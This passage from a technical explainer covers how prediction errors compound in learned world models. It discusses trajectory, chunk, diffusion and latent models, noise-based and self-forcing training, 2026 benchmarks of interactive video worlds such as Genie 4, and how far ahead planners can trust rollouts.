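$$\hat s_{t+h} = \hat f(s_t, h, \theta_\pi).$$

Their simulated robot arm needs five action numbers per step, or 2,500 for 500 steps, whereas 15 numbers describe its controller. The loss is squared error, or the negative log-likelihood for a version that predicts a probability distribution. One network makes predictions at all horizons. Any two moments in a recording can therefore serve as a training example, and the number of examples grows with the square of the recording's length. A hundred recordings of 500 steps contain about 12.5 million pairs, of which the team kept at most 100,000.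 These pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent examples would.

This trajectory-based model was less accurate than one-step models for about the first 25 steps. Beyond about 50 steps, its squared error was 5 to 10 times lower, even though the one-step models received the recorded actions. The result held on simulated cart-pole, arm and quadrotor data, and also on a real quadrotor, although the team had to test the real quadrotor model on its training flights.

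The controllers probably account for part of this success. A working controller brings the robot to roughly the same place from many starting states, and a model with a time index can learn that destination directly. The approach should help less with a system that doesn't settle.

The team also used the models to predict the total reward of a whole trial. These are the mean squared errors:

| Method | Cart-pole | Robot arm |
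|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-based model | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| One-step model, recorded actions | 0.057 | 0.485 |
| One-step model, actions recomputed from predicted states | 0.979 | 0.072 |
| Network that predicts the reward without any states | 0.446 | 0.074 |

The network in the last row also has no feedback, yet it did much worse than the trajectory-based model. Avoiding feedback therefore does not fully explain the trajectory-based model's better result. Learning how the state develops over time also seems to help.

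For control, the trajectory-based model is most useful for choosing one controller and keeping it fixed. On cart-pole, a search over controller parameters with this model found a good controller within two to four trials. But when Lambert and colleagues compared planning methods, using a one-step model and replanning after every step worked best. The trajectory-based model did better than the one-step model only when each was used to plan once, at the start. Frequent replanning also changes the controller in the middle of a recording, and the trajectory-based model can be trained only on stretches where the controller stayed the same.

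### Generating a whole segment together

Diffusion models offer a way to produce all the states of a segment at once. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several passes. To train one, developers add known noise $\varepsilon$ to recorded data and have a network predict that noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x^{(k)}, k, y) - \varepsilon\|^2.$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the recorded segment after $k$ rounds of added noise, and $y$ is the inputs that determine which segment to generate. Each pass can change an early state to fit a later one, whereas a rollout can't revise a state after using it to predict the next.

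*Diffusion World Model* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) predicts several steps at once for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. The model takes the current state, the first action and a target for the total reward, and it outputs the rest of the segment, which in most experiments is seven further states and eight rewards. The agent sums the predicted rewards and its estimate of the last state's value, and uses the total to train its value function.

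On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, agents trained with this diffusion model scored 0.643 on average, where 1 is expert performance. This was 44% higher than the 0.446 average for agents trained with one-step models. Most of the one-step agents did best with rollouts of one or two steps, while the diffusion agents showed no marked decline even at 31 steps. The main results use short segments because segments that long added little to the score.

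The 44% can't all be due to avoiding feedback. The diffusion model receives no actions after the first, so it predicts how the dataset's own behaviour might continue, not what the agent's current policy would lead to. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it helps, because it keeps value estimates close to the data. The one-step models had the harder task of following the current policy, including into states the dataset doesn't cover. In a fairer comparison, a Transformer generated the same kind of segment one element at a time. With two learning algorithms, the Transformer scored 0.442 and 0.519, and the diffusion model scored 0.679 and 0.641. Methods that use no model did about as well as the diffusion agents.

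Later versions restore the link to the agent's policy. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, generate actions along with the states and steer them towards what the current policy would do. They focus on a different drawback, that slow generation keeps segments short. If one route gives slightly more reward over the next three steps but another leads to a large reward on the fourth, choosing a three-step segment by its rewards will favour the wrong route. Steering generation with the agent's own long-term value estimates raised the final score on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, from 4,188 to 4,865, but made no real difference on Hopper. They didn't compare against one-step models, so these results aren't evidence about compounding error.

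### Chunks for both the model and the policy

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, from October 2026, makes the policy predict several steps too. It builds on TD-MPC2, an established method that turns each state $s$ into a compressed state $z$ and plans with a one-step model of $z$. The new method replaces two parts of it:

$$a_{t:t+H-1} = \pi(z_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1:t+H} = \hat f(z_t, a_{t:t+H-1}).$$

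The policy outputs a chunk of $H$ actions from the current compressed state, and the model outputs the $H$ states that follow, each in a single pass. The model's loss is the squared distance between every predicted $\hat z$ and the compressed version of the recorded state, with more weight on the nearer steps, plus a term for the predicted rewards. To train the policy, the method adjusts the actions to increase

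$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-2} \gamma^i R(\hat z_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) + \gamma^{H-1} Q(\hat z_{t+H-1}, a_{t+H-1}), \qquad \hat z_t = z_t,$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward and $Q$ the estimated value of everything from that point on. There is also a bonus for keeping the actions varied. Gradients pass through the model only once, which avoids the exploding and vanishing gradients of long rollouts.

The paper derives only the familiar error bound for a one-step rollout and proves nothing about the chunk model. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the one-step bound after three steps is 0.033. Whether a chunk model's third prediction has a smaller error than that depends on the data and the network. In the paper's measurements, the chunk models had lower error than the one-step rollout, but their error also rose with chunk length.

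The main test was 19 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot whose actions each consist of 61 numbers. Over three runs per task, the method had a higher average score than TD-MPC2 and four other methods. Training for 200,000 steps took 1.7 hours, compared with 3.6 for TD-MPC2, and choosing an action took 1.4 milliseconds instead of about 40. Most of the speedup in choosing actions comes from not planning at run time, which a policy without chunks could also achieve.

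Two variants help to show where the gains come from:

| Version | Walk | Run | Stairs | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 954 | 629 | 61 | 266 |
| Chunk policy with a one-step model | 22 | 10 | 37 | 36 |
| Full method plus planning at run time | 931 | 865 | 72 | 391 |

With a one-step model, the robot could no longer walk. Compounding prediction error probably didn't cause this, because the main experiments used chunks of three, with which the policy's objective depends on only two predicted states. The paper attributes the failure to unstable gradients, which seems more plausible. So the clearest benefit of chunks here is probably to training rather than to the accuracy of long forecasts.

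The best chunk lengths were 2 and 4, and performance fell at 5. A real four-legged robot stood on its hind legs for 20 seconds in 7 of 10 trials with the learned policy, compared with 4 of 10 with a method without a model. With so few trials, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### A hundred steps in chunks of ten

Longer horizons require chaining chunks, and feedback then returns. A horizon of 100 in chunks of 10 has 10 feedback steps instead of 100. (Strictly it is 9 instead of 99, since the first chunk starts from a real state.) It is tempting to conclude that the error will be ten times smaller, but each step now covers more ground. If $\epsilon_{10}$ is the largest new error a chunk adds by its last step, the Lipschitz bound becomes

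$$E_{100} \le \epsilon_{10}\,(1 + L^{10} + L^{20} + \dots + L^{90}).$$

The first row is the earlier one-step example, for comparison:

| Model | Bound after 100 steps, $L = 1$ | Bound after 100 steps, $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model, error 0.01 | 1.0 | 1,380 |
| Chunk model, $\epsilon_{10} = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 86 |
| Chunk model, $\epsilon_{10} = 0.05$ | 0.5 | 432 |
| Chunk model, $\epsilon_{10} = 0.10$ | 1.0 | 865 |
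| Chunk model, $\epsilon_{10} = 0.16$ | 1.6 | 1,380 |

At $L = 1$, the bound falls tenfold only if the model predicts ten steps ahead as accurately as one. If its ten-step prediction has an error of 0.10, there is no gain. At $L = 1.1$, the break-even error is 0.16, which is also the bound on the one-step model's error after ten steps. Predicting in chunks therefore helps only to the extent that the model predicts the end of a chunk more accurately than a ten-step rollout would, and chunking can't reduce the real system's own amplification of errors.

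Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, use this arrangement, with ten chunks of ten steps each. Their model takes a state and ten actions, predicts only the final state, and is trained on squared error. They measured prediction error along 100-step recordings of a robot solving a puzzle, using chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 steps. Longer chunks substantially reduced the error, while the one-step model's error kept growing.

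The full method solved this puzzle in 99% of trials and a task with eight cubes in 30%. Earlier model-based methods solved each task in at most 1% of trials. One of them also had a chunk model but used it only for planning, without training a value function on its rollouts, so a chunk model wasn't enough by itself. The full method also considers only action sequences that resemble recorded ones, which rules out most of the enormous number of possible chunks. It never succeeded at the hardest task, steering a humanoid through a giant maze, though the best method without a model reached 82%. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the abrupt changes in motion when feet hit the ground, which still make the model's errors accumulate.

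Chunks that were too long also made the agents worse, because a chunk fixes its actions before the intermediate states are known. If a cup starts to slip at the third step, a robot that executes all ten planned actions can't respond until the eleventh. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) notes that errors can build up this way when a scene changes quickly or involves a lot of contact. It adds a network that checks during execution whether the rest of the chunk still fits what the robot observes. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* executes only the first action of each chunk before computing a new chunk, which keeps the robot responsive but discards the other actions.

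Another option is to train one model on chunks of several lengths, as *FlexiWorld* (2026) does. Planning with chunks of ten actions instead of five was about 1.3 times as fast for goals 50 and 100 steps away, with a similar average success rate. The longer chunks also lowered rollout error on two tasks, but lower error didn't consistently lead to better control.

Video models that generate several frames at a time have the same limit. In *GroundedDream* (2026), for instance, the last generated frame of each chunk becomes the starting point of the next. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues for direct prediction over long horizons. It notes that many widely used world models still learn to predict only one or a few steps, and reach longer horizons by taking their own predictions as input.

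## What keeps long rollouts stable in latent and video world models?

Most world models still take their own predictions as inputs, so developers try to limit the resulting error. Some replace the camera image with a short learned list of numbers, called the latent state, and roll that out instead. Others have the model generate every frame and train it to predict well from its own imperfect frames.

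### Rolling out a compressed state

A latent world model has an encoder $e$, which turns an observation $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, and a dynamics function that predicts the next latent state:

$$z_t = e(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} = \hat f(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \quad \ldots$$

A latent world model still feeds its predictions back in, but it has less to get wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that most of what changes in a video, such as lighting, texture, background clutter and sensor noise, is irrelevant to any given task. A model that generates video of a robot arm in front of a window also has to predict every leaf moving outside. It will get the leaves wrong, and those errors can spread, as errors in predicting the blinking lights did in Talvitie's Mini-Golf. An encoder that discards the leaves avoids those errors.

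Developers can also train the encoder and the dynamics together, which favours states that are easy to predict. For example, when a ball moves across an image, which pixels change depends on where the ball was. If the latent state holds the ball's position and velocity, the model can predict the motion by adding the velocity to the position at each step. But if a pole is falling over and the task depends on its angle, the latent state has to include the angle, and errors in it will grow as fast as they would in the real system.

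The drawback is that the size of a latent error doesn't reliably indicate how wrong a prediction is. Multiplying every latent number by 0.1 cuts the squared error 100-fold without improving the model. Suppose also that the latent state has 64 numbers, one of which is 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is closed. A prediction that gets only the door wrong has a mean squared error of 1/64, or about 0.016. A prediction that is off by 0.2 in every number has an error of 0.04, more than twice as much, but may decode to nearly the right scene.

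The encoder may also have discarded important information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable needed to choose the safe action. In their example, a robot's internal state loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, so the model predicts a clear path. The latent error wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the obstacle is missing from both the target and the prediction.

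Decoding the latent state is one way to check a rollout for error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends reconstruction for this purpose, although it doesn't consider reproducing exact pixels the right goal. SkyJEPA decodes its latent state into position and velocity, so its developers could measure error in metres.

### Three latent losses

Prediction error in the latent space can't be the only training loss, because the encoder could then reduce the error to zero by mapping every observation to zero. Researchers call this collapse, and the main latent models differ in how they prevent it.

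MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given their rules. It has no loss on the latent state at all. Training encodes one real observation, rolls the latent state forward under the recorded actions, and at each step compares three predictions with what happened in the recorded game:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, \ell^{r}(\hat r_k,\, r_{t+k}) + \ell^{v}(\hat v_k,\, G_{t+k}) + \ell^{p}(\hat p_k,\, \pi_{t+k}) \Big].$$

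Here $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward (left out at $k=0$), $\hat v_k$ is the predicted value, and $\hat p_k$ is the predicted policy. The targets are the recorded reward, the return that followed, and the move probabilities from MuZero's search. With $K = 5$, the gradient passes back through five latent steps. This multi-step loss only requires the rollout to predict rewards, values and good moves accurately, so its latent state can drift arbitrarily far from the encoding of the real later screen without penalty.

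Training on recorded futures does little harm here, even in a random environment. The latent state after $k$ steps depends only on the starting observation and the actions, so the model doesn't sample a future that could conflict with the recorded one. It learns the average reward over all possible futures, which is what the expected value of a fixed action sequence requires. But the latent state doesn't represent any single one of those futures.

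Rewards alone give a weak signal when most steps pay nothing. TD-MPC2, the method that the chunk-wise policy work builds on, therefore adds a latent consistency loss. Leaving out the constant weights of the three terms, it minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \lambda^{k} \Big[\, \|\hat z_{t+k+1} - \mathrm{sg}(e(s_{t+k+1}))\|^2 + \ell^{r}(\hat r_{t+k},\, r_{t+k}) + \ell^{q}(\hat q_{t+k},\, q_{t+k}) \Big],$$

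where $\hat q$ is the predicted value of taking the action and $q$ is its target. The first term pulls each rolled-out latent state towards the encoding of the real next state. The mark sg stands for "stop gradient": training treats that encoding as a fixed target, so it can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Together with the reward and value terms, this discourages collapse. The usual settings are $H = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, which put 57% of the weight on the first step and 14% on the third.

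TD-MPC2 also splits the latent state into groups of eight numbers and forces the numbers in each group to be non-negative and add up to 1. This keeps the latent state bounded, so a rollout can't diverge to infinity, but it can still be wrong at every step.

V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model that Meta released in 2025, avoids collapse by freezing the encoder, which had already learned from a large collection of internet video. Only the dynamics function $\hat f$ learns, from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. Its loss adds a teacher-forced part and a rollout part:

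$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \big\|\hat f(z_{1:k}, a_{1:k}) - z_{k+1}\big\|_1 \;+\; \big\|\hat z_{3} - z_{3}\big\|_1, \qquad \hat z_3 = \hat f\big((z_1, \hat z_2),\, a_{1:2}\big).$$

(The model also receives the position of the robot's hand, omitted here.) The first part covers $T = 15$ predictions, all from real encoded frames, and a Transformer can compute them in parallel. The second part rolls out two steps, or half a second at four frames per second, so the model trains on only one state that it predicted itself. This keeps the training compute low and avoids long products of gradients. But freezing the encoder loses one advantage of latent models, because training can no longer reshape the state to make it easier to predict.

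### Adding noise to the past

Models that predict whole frames can't ignore irrelevant details, such as leaves moving outside a window. The simplest protection is to corrupt their inputs during training, an approach that became well known through particle simulators. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind and Stanford trained a graph network to simulate water, sand and other materials as thousands of particles. They trained it on single steps, but added a little random noise to each particle's recent velocities. Suppose a particle moves at a steady 0.100 per step and the noise raises the input to 0.103. The correct acceleration is zero, but the training target becomes −0.003 to cancel the error. Rollouts could then run for thousands of steps, although the network had never seen its own output in training.

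We can work out which errors this removes. Suppose that in some direction the recorded states vary with variance $\tau^2$ and the added noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear estimate of the true value multiplies the noisy one, measured from the average, by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

A model trained this way shrinks an error in that direction by the same factor before the dynamics act on it. For the pendulum on a string, all recorded states are the same distance from the pivot, so the factor is 0 and the model moves a stray prediction back onto the circle. Along the circle, the recorded states vary widely compared with the noise, so the factor is close to 1 and the model barely corrects an error in the angle. Training with noise therefore teaches a model to return to possible states, but not to the state the real system is in.

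GameNGen, which Google researchers published in 2024, applied the idea to images. It is a diffusion model that generates the video game DOOM at 20 frames per second from a player's key presses and about three seconds of past frames. Without noise added in training, the picture degraded within 20 to 30 frames even when the player stood still. The developers therefore added Gaussian noise of random strength, up to a fixed maximum, to the past frames during training. They also gave the network the noise strength as an input so that it can rely less on noisier frames. People shown short clips taken after five minutes of generated play were only slightly better than chance at telling them from clips of the real game.

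Strong noise on past frames can hide facts about the scene as well as flaws in the frames. Suppose a lamp stays either on (brightness 1) or off (brightness −1). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of exactly 1 leaves a 0.03% chance that the lamp was off. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 12%. A model that has learned to allow for this much noise, and is given only one past frame, would wrongly switch the lamp off about once every eight frames. With four past frames, all showing 1, the chance falls back to 0.03%. A longer memory therefore allows stronger noise, at least for facts that stay in view.

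Gaussian noise also differs from real drift, which can be a slow shift in colour, a missing chair or a face that gradually changes. Training with independent noise on each pixel doesn't specifically prepare the model for these errors.

### A separate noise level for every frame

A diffusion model already trains on noisy frames, since removing noise is how it generates them. Diffusion Forcing, a 2024 method from researchers at MIT, uses this for the past as well. It draws a separate noise level $k_t$ for each frame of a recorded sequence and trains the network to predict the noise in every frame:

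$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t} \big\|\varepsilon_\theta\big(x_1^{(k_1)}, \dots, x_t^{(k_t)};\; k_1, \dots, k_t\big) - \varepsilon_t\big\|^2.$$

Ordinary teacher forcing is the special case in which the past frames are clean and only the latest is noisy. Giving every frame the same noise level is close to generating a whole segment together. Training covers every combination in between, so the user can choose one afterwards. To generate a long video, the user runs the model frame by frame and labels finished frames as slightly noisy without adding noise to them. The network then corrects small flaws in those frames instead of copying them. The user can also keep distant frames noisier than near ones, which leaves the far future undecided while the next frame becomes definite.

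Both noise methods add noise to the recorded past, whereas scheduled sampling replaces it with a different past. The noisy past therefore still matches the recorded continuation, even in a random environment.

Dreamer 4 (Google DeepMind, 2025) trains an agent entirely inside a world model built with Diffusion Forcing. An encoder first compresses each frame, so this is a latent model that also produces video. A second training objective lets the network take large denoising steps, so it needs only four passes to generate a frame. The network predicts the clean frame directly, because predicting the change from noise to image left small errors that built up over long rollouts. During generation, the model also adds a little real noise to the past frames. The agent learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, a task that takes thousands of actions in a row, though it succeeded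 in under 1% of attempts.

### Training on the model's own videos

Self Forcing, which researchers at Adobe and the University of Texas at Austin published in 2025, trains a model on its own mistakes rather than on noise that imitates them. During training, the model generates a whole clip, conditioning each frame on the frames it has just produced, as it does in use. Comparing the clip with the recorded continuation would cause the same problem that hallucinated replay has in random environments.

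Self Forcing compares distributions instead. It asks whether the model's clips, taken together, look like a sample of real clips. In one version, two other networks estimate the gradient of the log-probability at a generated clip $x$, which is the direction in which to change the clip to make it more probable. One is a teacher, a large video model already trained on real footage. The other learns continually from the student's own output. The student's parameters then follow

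$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\nabla_x \log q_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \log p(x)\big)\, \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right],$$

where $q_\theta$ is the distribution of the student's clips and $p$ is the teacher's. (In practice, the networks compare clips after adding noise.) If too many of the student's clips are alike, the first term pushes them apart. If a clip is unlike real footage, the second pulls it towards something more realistic. When the two distributions match, the terms cancel and training stops changing the model. To save memory, the gradient doesn't pass into earlier frames, so the student treats its generated history as fixed, much as in Data as Demonstrator.

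The coin that hallucinated replay taught to turn over shows why this avoids the false lesson. Every real sequence is all heads or all tails. If the model's first flip is fair and its coin stays put with probability $r$ at each of nine further steps, the total variation distance between the model's sequences and the real ones is

$$1 - r^9.$$

This quantity is zero for the correct model, $r = 1$. It is 0.925 at $r = 0.75$, the value learned by matching recorded futures, because more than nine tenths of the generated sequences contain a turn that never happens. A generated continuation is never paired with a recorded beginning, so changing the correct model brings no improvement.

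A distribution loss can still cause other errors. The Kullback-Leibler divergence above is averaged over the student's clips, so it penalizes generating an impossible clip much more than leaving out a possible one. A model whose coin always lands heads has a divergence of only $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the coin occasionally turns over, which never really happens, the divergence is infinite before any noise is added. A student that can't represent everything may therefore drop some possible futures altogether. This reduces variety in entertainment, and it would make a planner treat the result of a coin toss as certain.

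The comparison also has to include the actions. Suppose a car follows its steering wheel in every recording, turning left in half of them and right in the other half. A model that ignores the steering commands and turns left or right at random would produce the same mixture of clips. The teacher can detect this error only if it also receives the steering commands.

The student learns only as far ahead as its comparison with the teacher reaches, and that comparison originally covered clips of about five seconds. *LongForcing* (2026) extends the teacher's supervision of the student's own rollouts to longer periods, for both interactive worlds and text-to-video generation. Its developers sampled interactive rollouts of up to 24 hours, but judged those by eye. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, groups noise and the "Forcing" methods as one of three responses to compounding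 error. The other two are building an explicit memory of past frames and reconstructing the scene in 3D.

### How long do the worlds of 2026 last?

Google announced Genie 4, its latest interactive world model, on 27 October 2026. Users type a description, then walk through the generated world and change it with text. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026).

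Part of Genie 4's stability comes from outside the video model. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, other Gemini models help maintain coherence and continuity, and Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames as they are generated to keep complex events on track. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, noted that Google also acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift in longer sessions. The newsletter collected examples viewers had spotted in Google's footage, including a castle tower that changes from square to round within about ten seconds. These are anecdotes, but anyone can check them. Google had shortened the demonstrations, so they are poor evidence of either stability or drift in long sessions.

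Independent tests are more informative, although the longest of them didn't include Genie 4. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongWM-Bench*, tested 12 interactive models on 300 tasks lasting 60 to 180 seconds. Earlier tests had mostly stopped at a minute, as *WorldRoamBench* (2026) does. These are some of the scores, all out of 100:

| Model | Image quality | Similarity on return | Ongoing change | Camera rotation |
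|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (at most 60 s) | 64.6 | – | 21.6 | – |
| HappyOyster | 63.9 | 62.8 | 21.8 | 93.3 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 66.9 | 79.8 | 12.9 | 95.9 |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 68.6 | 69.5 | 29.7 | 42.7 |
| DreamX-World | 62.9 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 90.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 66.1 | 79.3 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 65.0 | 39.4 | 0.9 | 95.6 |
| ABot-World | 50.3 | 34.6 | 4.1 | 81.7 |

"Similarity on return" measures how closely a place the camera has left and come back to matches its first appearance. "Ongoing change" is a language model's judgement of whether processes such as melting or flowing continue sensibly. The last column is the share of rotation commands that the camera followed. Human ratings of 40 tasks ranked the open models in nearly the same order on every measure, with rank correlations of at least 0.90.

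Ten of the twelve models scored between 60 and 70 for image quality, so most can now produce decent pictures over one to three minutes. They differ far more in how well they preserve the same world. Lyra 2.0, which builds explorable 3D scenes, and the older Matrix-Game 2.0 both scored about 79.4 for keeping the main subject stable from frame to frame. But when the camera returned to an earlier place, Lyra 2.0 scored 79.8 and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 24.8. One would expect this pattern from training that brings frames back to plausible images without restoring the particular scene.

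In 10 of the 11 models scored on returning to a place, the place looked more like it had on the previous visit than on the first. The most natural explanation is that once a model draws an invented detail, that detail becomes part of the history that later frames follow. But the previous visit is also more recent, so a model that forgets at a steady rate would show some of the same pattern.

A model can also score high on return because its camera barely turns away, so its memory is hardly tested. Cosmos 3 matched Lyra on this measure but carried out only 23.6% of the rotation commands, and its images moved the least of all the models. Across the benchmark, more motion was associated with lower similarity on return, although DreamX-World combined good control with fair memory. Many generated worlds also stay stable partly because too little happens in them. DreamX-World had the best score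 for ongoing change, at only 35.7, and eight models scored below 20.

The two kinds of drift can occur almost separately. A language model labelled the errors in each video from a set of 100 tasks. It flagged declining image quality in 84% of the Cosmos 3 videos but in only 2% of the Alaya-EVOKE videos. The scene still changed in most of the Alaya-EVOKE videos, with its appearance drifting in 77% and its layout in 75%.

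*LongWM-Bench* uses different scenes for its longer and shorter tasks, so its results don't isolate the effect of rollout length on error. For Echo-WM, similarity between successive visits was 72.7 in tasks of 60 to 90 seconds and 49.1 in tasks of 150 to 180 seconds, while similarity to the first visit was close to 58 in both. *WorldProbe* (2026) instead measures decline within each rollout, over up to 180 seconds. LingBot-World v2 lost visual quality less than half as fast as its predecessor, and ABot-World lost it more than five times as fast as LingBot-World v2. Among the models tested in both benchmarks, ABot-World had the lowest visual quality in each. LingBot-World v2 had the highest in *WorldProbe*, well ahead of DreamX-World, but DreamX-World was slightly ahead in *LongWM-Bench*.

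### Gaps in the training data

These benchmarks describe failures without tracing their cause. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, had the training data and the real simulators for 210 control tasks and games, so they could. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters, largely following the Dreamer 4 recipe, and separated three failures:

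- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the real starting image. Given a maze it has never seen, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- When the model ignores actions, it predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on what the agent does. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between examples and check whether the prediction error rises by more than 10%.
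- In scene divergence, the rollout includes an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play at the moment someone scores.

Compounding error appears only over a multi-step rollout, whereas a perceptual error is present at horizon zero and a model can ignore actions in its first prediction. So a long rollout that ends up wrong may have been wrong from the start, in which case better rollout training wouldn't have helped.

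Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the data. The errors concentrated in states that rarely appeared in the recordings, especially at the edges of the explored region. That alone doesn't prove their claim, since rare states may also be harder to predict, but their two interventions are stronger evidence.

The first changed only how often the model saw each recording. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the data and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%, so they continued training with every task sampled equally. Averaged over the 200 training tasks, this raised the accuracy of reconstructed images by 0.44 decibels and that of rollouts by 0.88 decibels, or roughly 18% less squared error. Training the encoder and decoder further with the old sampling changed reconstruction accuracy by −0.01 decibels, so the reconstruction gain came from balancing the data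 rather than from the additional training. The model's sensitivity to actions improved both on the training tasks and on the ten tasks it had never seen, but its reconstructions and rollouts on the unseen tasks became no more accurate.

The second intervention added new data for those ten tasks, 50 recordings each, collected in different ways. Accuracy is again in decibels, and the rollout column shows the advantage over a prediction that just repeats the last frame:

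| Added recordings | Reconstruction | Rollout advantage | Score when planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after equal sampling) | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions at all | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Before the new data, the rollouts had roughly 18 times the squared error of a frozen picture. Most of that error was perceptual. When Hansen and Wang retrained the dynamics on the random recordings but left the encoder and decoder unchanged, the rollout figure improved only from −12.5 to −11.3. Retraining all the parts raised it to +2.7. A general-purpose image encoder trained on far more data reconstructed images from the unfamiliar tasks well without retraining (36.6 decibels), so perceptual error may be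 the easiest kind to fix.

The curiosity recordings came from the model's own warning signs. Hansen and Wang decode a predicted latent state into an image, encode the image again, and measure how far the result is from where it started:

$$u = \|\hat z - e(\mathrm{decode}(\hat z))\|.$$

A latent state that doesn't correspond to any familiar image changes when it is decoded to an image and encoded again. The size of this change, divided by the amount of motion in the scene, had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout accuracy on 9,000 held-out sequences. How much the prediction fluctuates during denoising and how much it varies between random seeds predicted accuracy about as well. In a random environment, predictions would also vary between seeds when the model is right, so that signal may work less well outside simulators like these. The agent tried out action sequences in the model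 and executed the one with the highest $u$, which took it to the places the model handled worst.

The last column complicates the claim that better coverage is what matters. Adding recordings without actions, or recordings of random actions, made the rollouts far more accurate but the planning scores worse than adding no data. The untouched model planned better than a random policy, which scores 0.118, even though its decoded pictures were badly wrong, so its latent state must have kept useful information that the pictures didn't show. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, but expert recordings also gave the same score as human play, even though their rollouts were a full decibel worse. Which states the data cover seems to matter more than how many. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

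## How far ahead should a planner trust the model?

A longer rollout shows a planner more of an action's consequences, but its later states are less reliable. A planner that looks ten steps ahead can't tell a dead end from a through road if the difference only appears at step thirty. The usual remedy is to stop the rollout early and add a learned estimate of all the reward that follows. With a rollout of $H$ steps, the estimated value of the starting state is

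$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat V(\hat s_H),$$

where $\hat V$ is the learned value function. Park and colleagues describe the choice of $H$ as a dilemma. A large $H$ gives errors in $\hat V$ less weight, but it also lets more model error into the estimate.

We can put both errors into one formula. Let $e_V$ be the largest error in $\hat V$, $\epsilon_j$ the fresh error at step $j$ of the rollout, and $K_V$ the most that the true value can change per unit of distance between states. If the predicted rewards are right for the predicted states, the estimate is wrong by at most

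$$\sum_{j=1}^{H} \gamma^j K_V\, \epsilon_j + \gamma^H e_V.$$

Adding one more step brings in a new model error and shrinks the last term by a factor of $\gamma$. The extra step lowers the bound if

$$\gamma K_V\, \epsilon_{H+1} < (1-\gamma)\, e_V.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a value function that may be wrong by 10, the rollout should continue as long as the next step's error changes the true value by less than about 0.1. If the value function is wrong by only 1, the limit is 0.01.

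This condition doesn't include the length of the rollout so far, so if the fresh error is the same at every step, the best choice is either not to use the model at all or never to stop the rollout. There is a best length in between only if the fresh error grows along the rollout, as it does when the rollout moves away from the recorded states. For example, if the next step's error contributes 0.02 at first and 0.01 more at each later step, the best length is nine steps. This is only a bound, but it suggests that the right length depends on where the rollout goes and how good the value function is.

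### Planning again after every step

Model predictive control (MPC) limits the damage from drift by using only the beginning of each plan. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Roll out many candidate action sequences from that state.
3. Add up the predicted rewards of each sequence, with a learned value for the last state if there is one.
4. Execute the first action of the best sequence, discard the rest, and start again.

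Observing the real state removes the error that has built up in the starting state, or reduces it to sensor error, but it doesn't reduce the error that builds up within the next plan. With a one-step error of 0.01 and $L = 1.1$, the growth bound allows an error of 0.57 at the end of each 20-step plan. This error can affect even the first action, because the controller chooses that action based on the predicted later states.

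Suppose a car needs 15 metres to stop, but the model predicts that 10 are enough. At 20 metres from a wall, the best plan under the model is to keep driving and brake later. The controller repeatedly observes the exact distance and replans, but it gets the same answer until only 10 metres remain, too few to stop. Replanning from the correct state doesn't prevent the crash because every plan contains the same error about braking.

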